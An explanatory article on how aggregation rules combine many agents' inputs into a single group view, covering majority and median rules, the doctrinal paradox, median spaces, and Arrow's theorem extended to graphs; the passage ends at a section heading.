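# Collective information: how many agents' inputs become one group view of the same type

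## What is collective information?

Collective information is a single piece of information that represents a group's position and has the same form as what each member supplied. For example, suppose the five members of a hiring committee have to rank three candidates, Alice, Bob and Carol, with no ties. There are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible rankings. Each member picks one of them, and the committee as a whole must also end up with one of them.

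Many other problems have this shape. Students on a large online course grade one another's work, and the course needs one grade per student. Several search engines rank the same pages, and a website wants one merged list. Social choice theory, the study of how individual votes, preferences or judgments become collective ones, goes back to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who defended rival voting methods in 18th-century France. Researchers in other fields have mostly built methods for their own applications. Ulle Endriss (2020), in *Collective Information*, proposed treating all of these as one problem, with one model:

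F: Lⁿ → L

Here L is the type of information, meaning the set of all expressions that an agent may submit. For the committee, L is the set of six rankings. The number of agents is n, and an agent is any separate source of information, such as a person, a database or a computer program. A profile is a list of the n agents' inputs, and Lⁿ is the set of all such lists. The aggregation rule F assigns one element of L to every profile. Endriss assumes that L is finite, but the same definitions work for estimates of a weight or a temperature, where L is the set of real numbers.

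This allows F to be any of a huge number of rules. Five members with six choices each can produce 6⁵ = 7,776 profiles, and a rule may assign any of the six rankings to each profile, so there are 6⁷⁷⁷⁶ rules, a number with 6,051 digits. Nearly all of them are absurd, such as one that puts Alice first whatever anybody submits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that a rule in this sense is only the pairing of profiles with results, so two committees with different written procedures use the same rule if they would reach the same ranking from every profile.

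### Types and constraints

Endriss compares the six rankings with a task from linguistics. Researchers who build language software need sentences with reliable labels to test it on. One collection has 800 pairs of sentences, and online workers judge whether the first sentence in each pair entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. They can answer yes or no, or skip the pair, so there are 3⁸⁰⁰ possible partial annotations, a number with 382 digits.

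Size alone does not make a type hard to handle. An annotation breaks up into 800 separate issues, and any combination of answers is admissible. A ranking of Alice, Bob and Carol breaks up into three yes/no issues: is Alice above Bob, is Bob above Carol, and is Alice above Carol? The answers can combine in eight ways, but only six are rankings. The other two are cycles, such as Alice above Bob, Bob above Carol and Carol above Alice. Cycles violate transitivity, the constraint that anyone who puts Alice above Bob and Bob above Carol must put Alice above Carol. Consistent agents can produce an inconsistent group view because of constraints like this, which tie one issue to another.

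Inputs and outputs can also have different constraints. The hiring committee might ask its members for strict rankings but want only to divide the candidates into acceptable and unacceptable. L is then the set of all rankings with ties allowed, the input constraint forbids ties, and the output constraint permits at most two levels. In the annotation task, workers may skip pairs, but the finished annotation should cover every pair.

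*Judgment Aggregation with Rationality and Feasibility Constraints* (Endriss, 2018) gives an example from local politics. Five councillors vote on a school refurbishment, a summer festival and a car park, but the budget cannot cover all three. The budget is a feasibility constraint, which means it applies only to the result. The councillors are not expected to consider it when they vote, and each only has to back at least one project. Four back the school, three the festival and three the car park, so every project has a majority even though the town cannot afford all of them. One remedy is to choose an affordable outcome that agrees with the councillors' votes as often as possible, which here means the school plus either of the others. In other settings, the individuals face the stricter condition. A person who supports both subsidised health education and tax breaks for fast-food chains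 may seem irrational, yet a group might accept the same pair as a compromise.

Endriss's 2020 paper presents the grand challenge as working out how the features of L should affect the choice of F. An ontology, a formal description of some field of knowledge written in logic, has far more internal structure than a ballot. An online reviewer rates a handful of restaurants out of thousands, while a committee member ranks every candidate. A good rule for one kind of input is presumably not always a good rule for another, but some insights carry over, and Endriss lists several that have. For example, researchers have used rules designed for political elections to combine the answers of crowd workers. The Dutch research council funded a project on collective information from 2019 to 2025, which is listed among the grants of the University of Amsterdam's *Computational Social Choice Group*.

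### Basic rules and the types they need

Several of the simplest rules for combining inputs make no sense for some types of input. Suppose five builders estimate how many weeks a repair will take, and they answer 10, 10, 12, 15 and 33.

| Rule | Collective result | What the type must have | Result for the builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | The answer that more than half of the agents gave | Two possible answers | "Yes" to "more than 11 weeks?" |
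| Plurality | The value that the largest number of agents submitted | No structure | 10 |
| Median | The middle value when the inputs stand in ascending order | An order from lowest to highest | 12 |
| Average | The sum of the inputs divided by their number | An arithmetic scale | 16 |
| Distance-based | An admissible value with the smallest total distance from the inputs | A measure of distance | 12 or 16, depending on the distance |
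| Dictatorship | The input of one fixed agent | No structure | 33, if the fifth builder is the dictator |

Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, set out most of these rules and the structure each one needs. They also show that the median and the average are both distance-based rules. If distance is the plain difference between two numbers, the total distance from the builders' estimates is 28 for a result of 12 and 34 for a result of 16, and no other result has a total below 28. If the differences are squared before they are added, 16 has the lower total, 378 against 458 for 12, because squaring gives the one distant estimate much more weight.

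For the same reason, the median is less affected by a wild estimate than the average is. If the fifth builder had written 330 by mistake, the average would jump to 75.4 weeks, but the median would still be 12. There is also a democratic argument for the median. With an odd number of agents, it is the only value that a majority considers not too high and a majority considers not too low. With an even number, there are two middle values, and if they differ, the group needs some way to choose between them.

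The hiring committee cannot use the median or the average on whole rankings, because the six possible rankings do not line up from low to high. It can use plurality, or a distance-based rule that counts the pairs of candidates that two rankings put in opposite order. Suppose two members submit Carol–Bob–Alice, and the other three submit Alice–Bob–Carol, Bob–Alice–Carol and Bob–Carol–Alice. Plurality returns Carol–Bob–Alice, which has two supporters, while no other ranking has more than one. The distance-based rule returns Bob–Carol–Alice, which has the fewest total disagreements with the submitted rankings, five compared with six for Carol–Bob–Alice. The other three members submitted different rankings but all put Bob above Carol, and plurality over whole rankings ignores that agreement. For sets of yes/no judgments, the corresponding measure is the Hamming distance, which *Complexity of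 Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2014) defines as the number of propositions on which two sets differ.

Averaging has the strictest requirements of these rules. The psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) gave the standard test in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*: a statistic suits a scale if it still picks out the same point on the scale after any renumbering the scale permits. When numbers serve only as names, as on football shirts, any one-to-one renumbering is permitted, and only the most frequent value passes the test. When numbers record an order, any renumbering that keeps the order is permitted, and the median also passes. The average passes only if equal differences between numbers stand for equal differences in the thing measured.

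Averaging temperature forecasts gives the same result whether we convert them from Celsius to Fahrenheit before or after averaging. If three forecasters expect 10, 14 and 21°C, the average is 15°C, which is 59°F. Converting first gives 50, 57.2 and 69.8°F, which also average 59°F. The results always match because the conversion multiplies by a positive constant and adds another.

Letter grades fail the test because they give only an order, not the distances between grades. Suppose three examiners give an essay A, D and D. With A = 4, B = 3, C = 2 and D = 1, the average is 2, a C. With A = 10, B = 4, C = 2 and D = 1, which keeps the same order, the average is 4, a B. The median is D under either numbering. A university that computes grade-point averages has therefore decided for itself how far apart the grades are, because the examiners didn't supply that information.

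Experts' estimates of an earthquake's size can be averaged, but the result depends on the scale used. Each whole step in magnitude means ten times the measured wave amplitude and about 32 times the energy, according to the US Geological Survey (USGS) in *Earthquake Magnitude, Energy Release, and Shaking Intensity*. If three experts put a past earthquake at magnitudes 5, 6 and 7, the average magnitude is 6. The corresponding amplitudes are in the ratio 1 to 10 to 100, and their average, 37, corresponds to a magnitude of about 6.6. Averaging the energies gives about 6.7. All three calculations are correct, and the group can't tell from the estimates alone which one to adopt. The median estimate is magnitude 6 on all three scales.

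Researchers disagree about how strictly to apply the test. Stevens conceded that averaging ranked data often gives useful results, and he saw little point in forbidding it. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to statistical software that uses his categories to guide the choice of method, because this ignores old criticisms and decades of work in data analysis. Their objection counts against a mechanical ban, but it does not solve the problem of a group whose collective grade changes from C to B depending on which arbitrary numbers are assigned to the grades.

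### Conditions on a rule

Several rules can usually combine inputs of the same type, and theorists compare these rules by which axioms, or general conditions, they satisfy. Collective rationality requires the result to meet the constraint whenever every input does. Independence requires the result on one issue to depend only on what the agents submitted about that issue. Anonymity requires the result to stay the same when agents swap inputs. Neutrality requires the rule to treat issues or alternatives alike. Unanimity requires the group to accept whatever every agent accepts.

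There can be good reasons to break some of these. A company that gives votes in proportion to shares violates anonymity. A jury that needs a two-thirds majority to convict violates neutrality, which the presumption of innocence justifies. Unanimity seems the safest of the five. *What aggregation rules can be classified as logical concepts?* (2026) makes it part of the definition of an aggregation rule and says it is hard to imagine an argument against it. That is right as long as inputs and outputs obey the same constraint. If all five councillors had wanted the school, the festival and the car park, the town still could not have paid for all three, so any rule that respects the budget would have had to overrule them.

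Endriss and colleagues warn that the axioms are stronger than they look, and several basic rules fail at least one of them. Dietrich and List find that taking the median or the average issue by issue satisfies independence and anonymity but does not guarantee collective rationality. Distance-based rules that choose only among consistent results guarantee collective rationality but violate independence. A dictatorship satisfies both independence and collective rationality, since the result is always the dictator's own consistent input, but it violates anonymity.

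### Representing a stance and estimating a fact

Whether an axiom matters depends on what the group wants the result for. Conitzer and Sandholm (2012), in *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, describe two views of voting. In the first, people have different preferences, and voting is a way to find a compromise that serves them well overall. In the second, some candidates really are better than others, votes are noisy estimates of their quality, and the task is to infer the truth from those votes. *Objective Social Choice* (2020) calls these "subjective" and "objective" social choice.

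Majority rule has a defence of each kind. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, it is the only rule that accepts every possible profile, satisfies anonymity and neutrality, and responds positively to votes, so that extra support never harms an option and always breaks a tie in its favour. His proof does not depend on either option being correct. Condorcet's argument applies when one option is correct and each voter independently has the same better-than-even but imperfect chance of finding it. A majority of three or more voters is then more likely to be right than any one of them.

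The two aims can conflict when agents differ in skill. Suppose three workers label a sentence pair, one of whom is right 95% of the time and the other two 60% each, with independent errors. The majority label is right about 82% of the time, while copying the best worker gives 95%. For someone who wants the correct label, dictatorship is the better of these two rules, and requiring anonymity lowers accuracy. If the three were voting on where to hold a party, letting one of them decide would be unfair, however skilled that worker was at labeling.

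Which aim applies is not always obvious. *Truth-Revealing Participatory Budgeting* (Han, Ivaniuk and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where residents aged 12 and over help decide how to spend a million dollars a year. They choose from about 20 projects with short descriptions and no detailed plans. Most theorists treat such votes as preferences and ask whether the outcome is fair. Han and colleagues treat them as evidence about which projects will work as intended, since some chosen projects later turn out to be unsafe or to cost too much. The ballot does not show whether a resident who votes for a playground wants a playground or thinks this one will turn out well.

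## Why can consistent agents produce an inconsistent group view?

A group that takes a majority vote on each of several connected questions can contradict itself even when none of its members does. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts judge whether greenhouse gas concentrations will exceed 650 parts per million in 2050 (p), whether the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free that year if they do (if p then q), and whether it will be ice-free that year (q).

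| | High concentration (p) | Link (if p then q) | Ice-free ocean (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Expert 2 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Expert 3 | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Majority | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

Expert 2 expects the high concentration but doubts that it would melt all the ice. Expert 3 accepts that it would but expects a lower concentration. Each expert's position is consistent, including Expert 1's. But two of the three experts accept p, two accept "if p then q", and two reject q, so the panel accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

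Rankings can go wrong in the same way. Suppose three voters rank Alice, Bob and Carol.

| | Ranking | Alice above Bob? | Bob above Carol? | Alice above Carol? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Alice–Bob–Carol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voter 2 | Carol–Alice–Bob | Yes | No | No |
| Voter 3 | Bob–Carol–Alice | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | A cycle | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority puts Alice above Bob, Bob above Carol and Carol above Alice. Whichever candidate the group picks, two of the three voters prefer the same other candidate. If it picks Alice, for instance, Voters 2 and 3 both prefer Carol. Grandi's *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* dates the discovery of such cycles to Condorcet's work of 1785.

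The same thing can happen with numbers. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, three experts estimate a country's productivity, employment and GDP for a future year. They all agree that GDP equals productivity (GDP per worker) times employment (the number of workers), and each expert's estimates satisfy this equation.

| | Productivity (thousand euros) | Employment (millions) | GDP (billion euros) | Productivity × employment (billion euros) |
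|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 | 2,756 |
| Median | 106 | 26 | 2,900 | 2,756 |
| Average | 103 | 30 | 3,016 | 3,090 |

The median GDP is 144 billion euros higher than the product of median productivity and median employment. The average GDP is about 74 billion lower than the product of the other two averages. The averages disagree because the expert who expects by far the most workers also expects each of them to produce the least. When estimates of two quantities vary in opposite directions, the average of their products is lower than the product of their averages.

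Averages do preserve constraints that only involve addition. If the experts had estimated the number of men at work, the number of women and the total, the average total would have equalled the sum of the other two averages. Medians can break even these constraints. If the three experts' estimates for men and women, in millions, are 1 and 1, 2 and 3, and 3 and 2, their totals are 2, 5 and 5. The medians are 2 million men, 2 million women and 5 million workers. A geometric average, which multiplies the three estimates and takes the cube root, preserves products but not sums. So neither the ordinary nor the geometric average would guarantee a consistent result for a panel that had to estimate men, women, total employment, productivity and GDP together.

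### The doctrinal paradox

The modern study of the logical version began with courts. In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager (1986) argued that a court will act consistently from case to case if each of its judges does. They found no such simple relationship for the coherence of the court's law, because that also depends on how well the judges' ideas of coherence fit together.

Kornhauser and Sager's standard example is a claim for breach of contract, set out in *The Many as One* (2004). The defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct breached it. One judge finds both a valid contract and a breach. Another thinks the conduct would have breached the contract, but that the contract was not valid. The third finds a valid contract but no breach. If the court votes on each issue and then applies the law to the results, the defendant loses 2–1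 on both issues and is liable. If the judges vote directly on liability, the defendant wins 2–1. Kornhauser and Sager named this the doctrinal paradox. The judges' views are the same under both procedures, so the outcome depends on which procedure the court uses.

Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, suggested that judges discuss questions such as whether the outcome matters more than the reasons for it, then hold a "metavote" on which procedure to use. That would produce a verdict, but the court would still have to disregard at least one of its three majorities.

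Some conflicts of this kind are not a problem. In their 2004 article, Kornhauser and Sager describe three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care only about food, and Jane cares only about convenience. Patricia thinks the bistro has better food, Lisa and Jane think the rib restaurant does, and the bistro is more convenient. If the friends vote on reasons, one majority decides that food is what matters, another decides that the rib restaurant has better food, and so the group picks the rib restaurant. If they vote directly on where to eat, Patricia and Jane choose the bistro. Kornhauser and Sager think the friends should go to the bistro, because people have the final say over their own preferences and need not justify them to the group. A judgment about whether a contract was valid is different, because it can be right or wrong by a standard outside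 the judge's own mind.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, showed that the problem does not depend on legal doctrine. In one of their examples, the workers at an employee-owned company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will support the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three workers rejects a different condition and accepts the other two. Every condition therefore has a 2–1 majority, although all three workers oppose the sacrifice. If the group voted only on the conditions and acted on the results, it would give up the pay rise, which none of its members wanted.

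The votes can take place at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party that decides by majority in January to promise lower taxes, and in June to promise more spending on defence. In September it must decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier promises limit what it can consistently say. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group can follow the majority on every issue or keep its overall position rational, but it cannot always do both. They also proved that the problem affects other voting rules that treat each issue separately.

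### When majority voting is safe

Majority voting produces a consistent group view when the issues are unconnected, as in the task of labelling 800 pairs of sentences. It also does so when issues are connected in certain ways, but stating exactly which ones requires a standard way to write constraints on yes/no issues.

A literal is an answer to a single issue, such as "p" or "not p". A clause is a statement that at least one literal in a list holds, such as "p or q or not r". Any constraint on a finite number of yes/no issues is equivalent to a set of clauses that must all hold. For example, "if p then q" becomes "not p or q", and "p and q cannot both hold" becomes "not p or not q".

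Grandi and Endriss proved in *Lifting Integrity Constraints in Binary Aggregation* that, with an odd number of agents (at least three), majority voting preserves a constraint if and only if the constraint can be expressed using clauses of at most two literals.

The wording of a constraint can make it look more complicated than it is. Suppose a constraint requires both "p or q or r" and "p or q or not r". Each clause has three literals, but together they amount to "p or q", because r cannot both hold and fail. A constraint's prime implicates do not depend on its wording. A prime implicate is a clause that follows from the constraint but would no longer follow if we deleted any of its literals. Endriss gives the example of a constraint that requires "p or q" and "if p then r". Its prime implicates are "p or q", "not p or r" and "q or r". The last follows because if q fails, p must hold, and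 then r must hold too. Every constraint is equivalent to its prime implicates taken together, so majority voting is safe exactly when none of them has more than two literals.

Short clauses are safe because any two majorities of the same group must share a member. Suppose seven agents all satisfy "p or q". For the group to violate the clause, at least four agents must reject p and at least four must reject q. Since there are only seven agents, at least one must reject both, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for "not p, or q", for any other odd number of agents, and for each clause in a constraint made up of many such clauses.

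Longer clauses are unsafe because three majorities need not have a member in common. For example, if three agents each accept a different item in "p or q or r" and reject the other two, each agent satisfies the clause. But every item loses 2–1, so the group accepts none of them and violates the clause.

This extends to every constraint that fails the test. Such a constraint has a prime implicate with three or more literals. Deleting any one literal leaves a clause that no longer follows from the constraint, so some admissible input satisfies that literal and no other in the original clause. Suppose three agents submit such inputs, each for a different literal. Those three literals each lose 2–1, any others in the clause lose 3–0, and the result violates the clause. If a larger odd number of agents divide as evenly as possible among the same three inputs, still no literal in the clause wins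 a majority.

When the number of agents is even, ties can make the group view inconsistent. If two agents accept only p and two accept only q, all four satisfy "p or q", but a group that requires more than half the votes for acceptance will reject both p and q. Grandi and Endriss show that if every agent satisfies an implication such as "if p then q", the group will too, however it treats ties, as long as it treats all issues alike. The same holds for "p or q" if ties count as acceptance, and for "not both" if ties count as rejection.

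The test determines whether a contradiction is possible, not how likely it is. Three voters who each submit one of the six rankings of Alice, Bob and Carol can produce 216 profiles, and only 12 of these lead to a cycle. In the contract case, each judge has four consistent positions to choose from, and 6 of the 64 possible profiles lead to a contradiction. Real opinions are not spread evenly over the profiles, so these counts don't give probabilities. But they show that a committee could vote issue by issue for a long time before it reached a contradiction.

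### Why the examples fail

The voting cycle and the doctrinal paradox have the same cause. Written as a clause, transitivity is "Alice is not above Bob, or Bob is not above Carol, or Alice is above Carol", and all three literals are needed. The law of contract gives a clause of the same form, "no valid contract, or no breach, or liable". The voters' yes and no answers also match the three climate experts' acceptances and rejections row by row. The judges' findings match them too, once two rows are swapped.

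The law also holds a defendant liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. These requirements are two-literal clauses, "not liable, or valid contract" and "not liable, or breach", so majority voting always satisfies them. A court that votes on all three questions can therefore contradict itself only by finding a valid contract and a breach but no liability.

Grandi finds three-literal clauses behind other well-known paradoxes. In one that the political scientist Moisey Ostrogorski described in 1902, voters support whichever of two parties they agree with on most issues. Suppose one voter agrees with the Mountain Party only on the economy, another only on foreign policy, and a third on both. All three agree with the Plain Party on social policy. The Plain Party wins the election 2–1, even though most voters disagree with it on the economy and most disagree with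 it on foreign policy. The rule that links a voter's choice of party to the three issues can be written as six clauses of three literals each.

This inconsistency doesn't arise when the view is a single number. We can split a view about the right rate of inheritance tax into yes/no questions about whether the rate should be above zero, above 10%, and so on. The only links between these questions are implications, such as that someone who wants a rate above 10% must want one above zero. In *The Condorcet set*, Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2011) consider a population in which 20% want no inheritance tax, 35% want a rate of 10% and 45% want a rate of 50%. Since 80% want some tax but only 45% want a rate above 10%, majority voting on the yes/no questions leads to 10%. This is also the median rate. When the view is a single number and there are no ties, majority voting and taking the median always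 give the same result.

The same connection explains why the medians failed in the GDP example. We can ask the three experts whether productivity will be at most 106 thousand euros, whether employment will be at most 26 million, and whether GDP will be at most 2,756 billion. Anyone who answers yes about productivity and employment must also answer yes about GDP. This constraint is another three-literal clause. Expert 3 answers yes to all three, Expert 2 only to the question about productivity, and Expert 1 only to the one about employment. The majority answers are yes, yes and no, as they were for the climate experts and the judges.

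### Median spaces

In *Abstract Arrowian Aggregation*, Nehring and Puppe (2010) describe the safe cases in terms of the contradictions that a constraint rules out. A critical family is a set of answers that cannot all hold together, but could if any one of them were removed. "Alice above Bob", "Bob above Carol" and "Carol above Alice" form a critical family of three. Negating every literal in a prime implicate gives a critical family, so the two descriptions are equivalent. Nehring and Puppe call a set of admissible views a median space if all its critical families have exactly two members. Issue-by-issue majority voting always gives a consistent result if and only if the admissible views form a median space and the number of agents is odd. They first published this result in 2007, and they suggest that the main idea goes back to a 1952 paper by Guilbaud.

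Median spaces are named for the median of three views, which is the view that agrees with at least two of them on each issue. Any three views in a median space have an admissible median. In the full set of rankings, the three voters' views have no admissible median, because the only candidate is the cycle.

Nehring and colleagues show that median spaces are also exactly the cases where the order of voting never matters. Suppose the court votes on one question at a time and accepts whatever its earlier decisions imply. If it starts with the contract and the breach, it must find the defendant liable. If it starts with liability and the contract, it must conclude that there was no breach. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore determine the verdict without changing any judge's mind.

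### Different constraints on inputs and results

These results assume that the group's view must meet the same constraint as the agents' inputs. In 2018, Endriss extended the test to cases where the two constraints differ. Majority voting is safe if the input constraint implies the output constraint and every prime implicate of the output constraint that has three or more literals follows from some prime implicate of the input constraint that has at most two.

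The input constraint has to imply the output constraint. Otherwise, every agent could submit the same input, admissible for an individual but not for the group, and the majority would return it. This could happen in the council with money for only two of its three projects.

Endriss also gives an example in which majority voting is safe although it could not preserve either constraint on its own. In terms of a town council, suppose there are five proposed projects: a school, a library, a festival, a car park and a playground. Each councillor must support the school or the library, and at least one of the other three projects. The town must fund at least one of the school, the library and the festival. Majority voting could not preserve either constraint on its own because each contains a three-literal clause that we cannot shorten. But the majority will always accept the school or the library,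 since every councillor supports at least one of them, and either meets the town's requirement. The majority may reject all three of the other projects, which no councillor could do, but the town's constraint allows that.

Endriss presents the two conditions as both necessary and sufficient, but the condition on longer clauses is not necessary. Suppose there are four projects, each councillor must support at least two of them, and the town must fund at least one. The shortest clauses that follow from the councillors' constraint have three literals, since a councillor could reject any two projects but not three. The condition therefore fails, but majority voting is still safe. Five councillors cast at least ten votes in favour, while a majority can reject all four projects only if each has at most two supporters, which is at most eight votes in total. The proof of necessity assumes that each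 agent can satisfy one literal of a long clause and reject all the rest, which these councillors cannot do.

The same counting argument works for clauses of any length. With an odd number of agents, the majority satisfies a clause whenever every agent satisfies at least half of its literals. Any agent that satisfies a two-literal clause meets this condition, since it satisfies at least one of the two literals.

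## Why does no fair rule that decides point by point always work?

Majority voting is only one way to decide each issue separately. A group could instead require two-thirds support, give some members extra votes, or use a different rule for each issue. For rankings of three or more candidates, none of these changes guarantees a consistent result. The only issue-by-issue rules that guarantee consistency and respect unanimous views are those that copy one fixed member's ranking. For other types of information, slightly more rules meet both conditions.

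### Treating people and propositions alike

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule meeting three conditions always returns group judgments that are complete, consistent and closed under logical implication. The theorem applies to any group of two or more people who judge at least two propositions, P and Q, together with "P and Q". The rule must accept every profile of consistent and complete judgments, satisfy anonymity, and satisfy systematicity, which combines independence and neutrality. Systematicity means that if the same people accept two propositions, the group must accept both or reject both.

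In the contract case, exactly two of the three judges think that the contract was valid, two think that the defendant's conduct was a breach, and two think that the defendant is not liable. A rule that counts judges equally and treats statements alike must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. If the court accepts them all, it contradicts the law by finding a valid contract and a breach but no liability. If it rejects them all, it also contradicts the law, because it holds the defendant liable while finding no valid contract and no breach.

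The argument extends to larger groups. If the number of judges is odd, we can add judges in pairs, one who accepts validity, breach and liability and one who rejects all three. Each pair adds one supporter to each statement, so the three still have equal support. If the number is even, half the judges can find the contract valid and half invalid. "Valid" and "not valid" then have equal support, and the court must accept both or neither.

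This proof depends on treating a proposition and its negation alike. Suppose the court accepts that there is a valid contract, a breach or liability only if every judge does. This rule decides each issue separately, gives every judge the same power and is always consistent, because the judges unanimously accept liability exactly when they unanimously accept both validity and breach. In the contract case, the court would find no valid contract, no breach and no liability. A court might welcome a rule that favours defendants, but a panel that only wants to establish the facts has less reason to. A committee that must rank its candidates without ties can't use a rule like this, since refusing to put Alice above Bob means putting Bob above Alice.

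### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow first published his theorem on rankings in 1951. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains, he required a rule to handle any preferences people might have, respect unanimous ones, avoid dictatorship, and compare two alternatives using only people's preferences between those two. Except in the simplest cases, no rule meets all four requirements. Arrow did not require a rule to treat people or alternatives equally.

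Endriss and Grandi (2016) restate the theorem in *Graph Aggregation* as a claim about preserving a type. Besides unanimity, they require a rule to be grounded, meaning it accepts no comparison that all the agents reject. With three or more alternatives, any unanimous, grounded and independent rule that always turns complete and transitive orders into an order of the same type must be a dictatorship.

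When a committee of three ranks Alice, Bob and Carol without ties, the members can divide over each pair of candidates in eight ways. A rule must follow the members in the two cases where they all agree, but it can decide the other six either way. That gives 2⁶ = 64 possible rules for one pair and 64³ = 262,144 for all three pairs. Only three of these always produce a ranking, and each copies a different member's ranking. With only two candidates, the problem disappears because there is no second comparison to contradict the first.

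Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, prove that a rule meeting all of Arrow's conditions except transitivity will sometimes rank all the alternatives in a cycle. A committee using such a rule could therefore rank each of its five finalists below another.

When agents can declare ties, "independent" can mean two things. Arrow let the group's comparison of Alice and Bob depend on everything the agents say about those two. Endriss and Grandi's condition is stricter, because whether the group considers Alice at least as good as Bob can depend only on which agents consider her at least as good. They treat the two conditions as the same, but Dietrich (2015), in *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others*, points out that they are equivalent only if there are no ties. For example, a committee might follow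 the chair's ranking and use the deputy's only to break the chair's ties. This rule satisfies Arrow's condition but not the stricter one. The chair is still a dictator in the sense of Arrow's theorem, because the group only has to follow a dictator's strict preferences.

### From rankings to graphs

Endriss and Grandi's main result covers directed graphs, which can represent much more than rankings. A directed graph is a set of points with arrows between some of them. A ranking becomes a graph if we draw an arrow from each candidate to every candidate ranked below it. Arrows can also show who influences whom in a social network, which items belong in the same cluster, or which arguments attack which others. Each agent submits a graph on the same points, and the rule must return one graph.

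Whether an independent rule can preserve a constraint depends on what else the constraint requires agents to accept when some arrows are fixed as present or absent.

| Kind of constraint | What it forces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contagious | Anyone who accepts one arrow must accept a neighbouring one | Transitivity: if Bob is above Carol, anyone who puts Alice above Bob must put Alice above Carol |
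| Implicative | Anyone who accepts two particular arrows must accept a third | Transitivity: "Alice above Bob" and "Bob above Carol" require "Alice above Carol" |
| Disjunctive | Everyone must accept at least one of two arrows | Completeness: Alice is above Bob or Bob is above Alice |

A constraint is contagious only if it has this effect throughout the graph, while one instance is enough to make it implicative or disjunctive. All three definitions also require enough admissible graphs for agents to disagree about the arrows involved.

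Endriss and Grandi prove two theorems about unanimous, grounded and independent rules on graphs with at least three points. If the rule preserves a constraint that is contagious and implicative, it must be an oligarchy, accepting an arrow exactly when every member of some fixed group does. If the constraint is also disjunctive, that group has only one member, and the rule is a dictatorship. Neither theorem covers arrows from a point to itself.

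### How the proof works

Suppose again that a committee ranks Alice, Bob and Carol without ties. Under an independent rule, whether the group puts Alice above Bob depends only on which members do. Each of the six possible arrows therefore has a list of winning coalitions, the sets of members whose support gets that arrow accepted when everyone else opposes it. Unanimity puts the whole committee on every list, and groundedness keeps the empty coalition off them all.

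So far, each arrow could have a different list. The chair might decide between Alice and Bob, for example, while a majority decides between Bob and Carol. Contagion makes the lists identical. Suppose coalition S wins for "Alice above Bob", its members submit Alice–Bob–Carol, and everyone else submits Bob–Carol–Alice. The whole committee puts Bob above Carol, so the group does too. The group also puts Alice above Bob, because S wins for that arrow, so by transitivity it must put Alice above Carol. Only the members of S put her there, so S also wins for "Alice above Carol". Similar profiles extend this to the other four arrows. The rule must therefore be neutral, although Arrow did not assume neutrality.

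Now suppose that S and T are both winning coalitions, and the members submit these rankings:

| Members | Ranking | Alice above Bob? | Bob above Carol? | Alice above Carol? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In both S and T | Alice–Bob–Carol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only in S | Carol–Alice–Bob | Yes | No | No |
| Only in T | Bob–Carol–Alice | No | Yes | No |
| In neither | Carol–Bob–Alice | No | No | No |

The group must rank Alice above Bob because the winning coalition S does, and Bob above Carol because the winning coalition T does. It must then rank Alice above Carol, which only the members who belong to both S and T support. The overlap of two winning coalitions is therefore also a winning coalition.

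Majority voting fails at this step. If S contains Voters 1 and 2 from the earlier voting cycle and T contains Voters 1 and 3, the table reproduces that cycle. S and T are both majorities, but they share only Voter 1, who is not a majority alone.

Adding supporters to a winning coalition S never turns it into a losing one. Suppose the members of S submit the ranking Alice–Bob–Carol, some additional members submit Alice–Carol–Bob, and the rest submit Carol–Alice–Bob. The group puts Alice above Bob because everyone does, and Bob above Carol because S does, so it must put Alice above Carol. Only S and the additional members put Alice above Carol, so together they form a winning coalition.

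The argument so far has used only transitivity, which already leads to an oligarchy. In a finite committee, the overlap of all the winning coalitions is itself a winning coalition, and it can't be empty. The group accepts an arrow exactly when everyone in that overlap does. If the committee may leave candidates unranked, the oligarchy can include every member. That treats the members equally but may decide very little. The three voters in the cycle don't all agree on the order of any two candidates, so their group view would leave every candidate unranked.

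Completeness rules this out. If the members of S put Alice above Bob and everyone else puts Bob above Alice, the group has to accept one of the two rankings, so either S or the rest of the committee wins. Logicians call a family of coalitions with all these features an ultrafilter. *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (Nagai and Ono, 2026) gives a short argument that an ultrafilter on a finite group always consists of the coalitions that contain one particular agent.

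Suppose nobody in a committee of five could win alone. Then any four members would win together. There are five such coalitions, and no member belongs to all of them, so their overlap would be a winning coalition with no members. Groundedness rules that out, so at least one member must be able to win alone. No coalition can win without this member, because its overlap with the coalition of this member alone would again be empty. The group therefore accepts exactly what this member accepts.

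The last step requires a finite group. For infinitely many agents, Peter Fishburn used ultrafilters in 1970 to construct rules that satisfy Arrow's conditions and have no dictator.

### Constraints that survive

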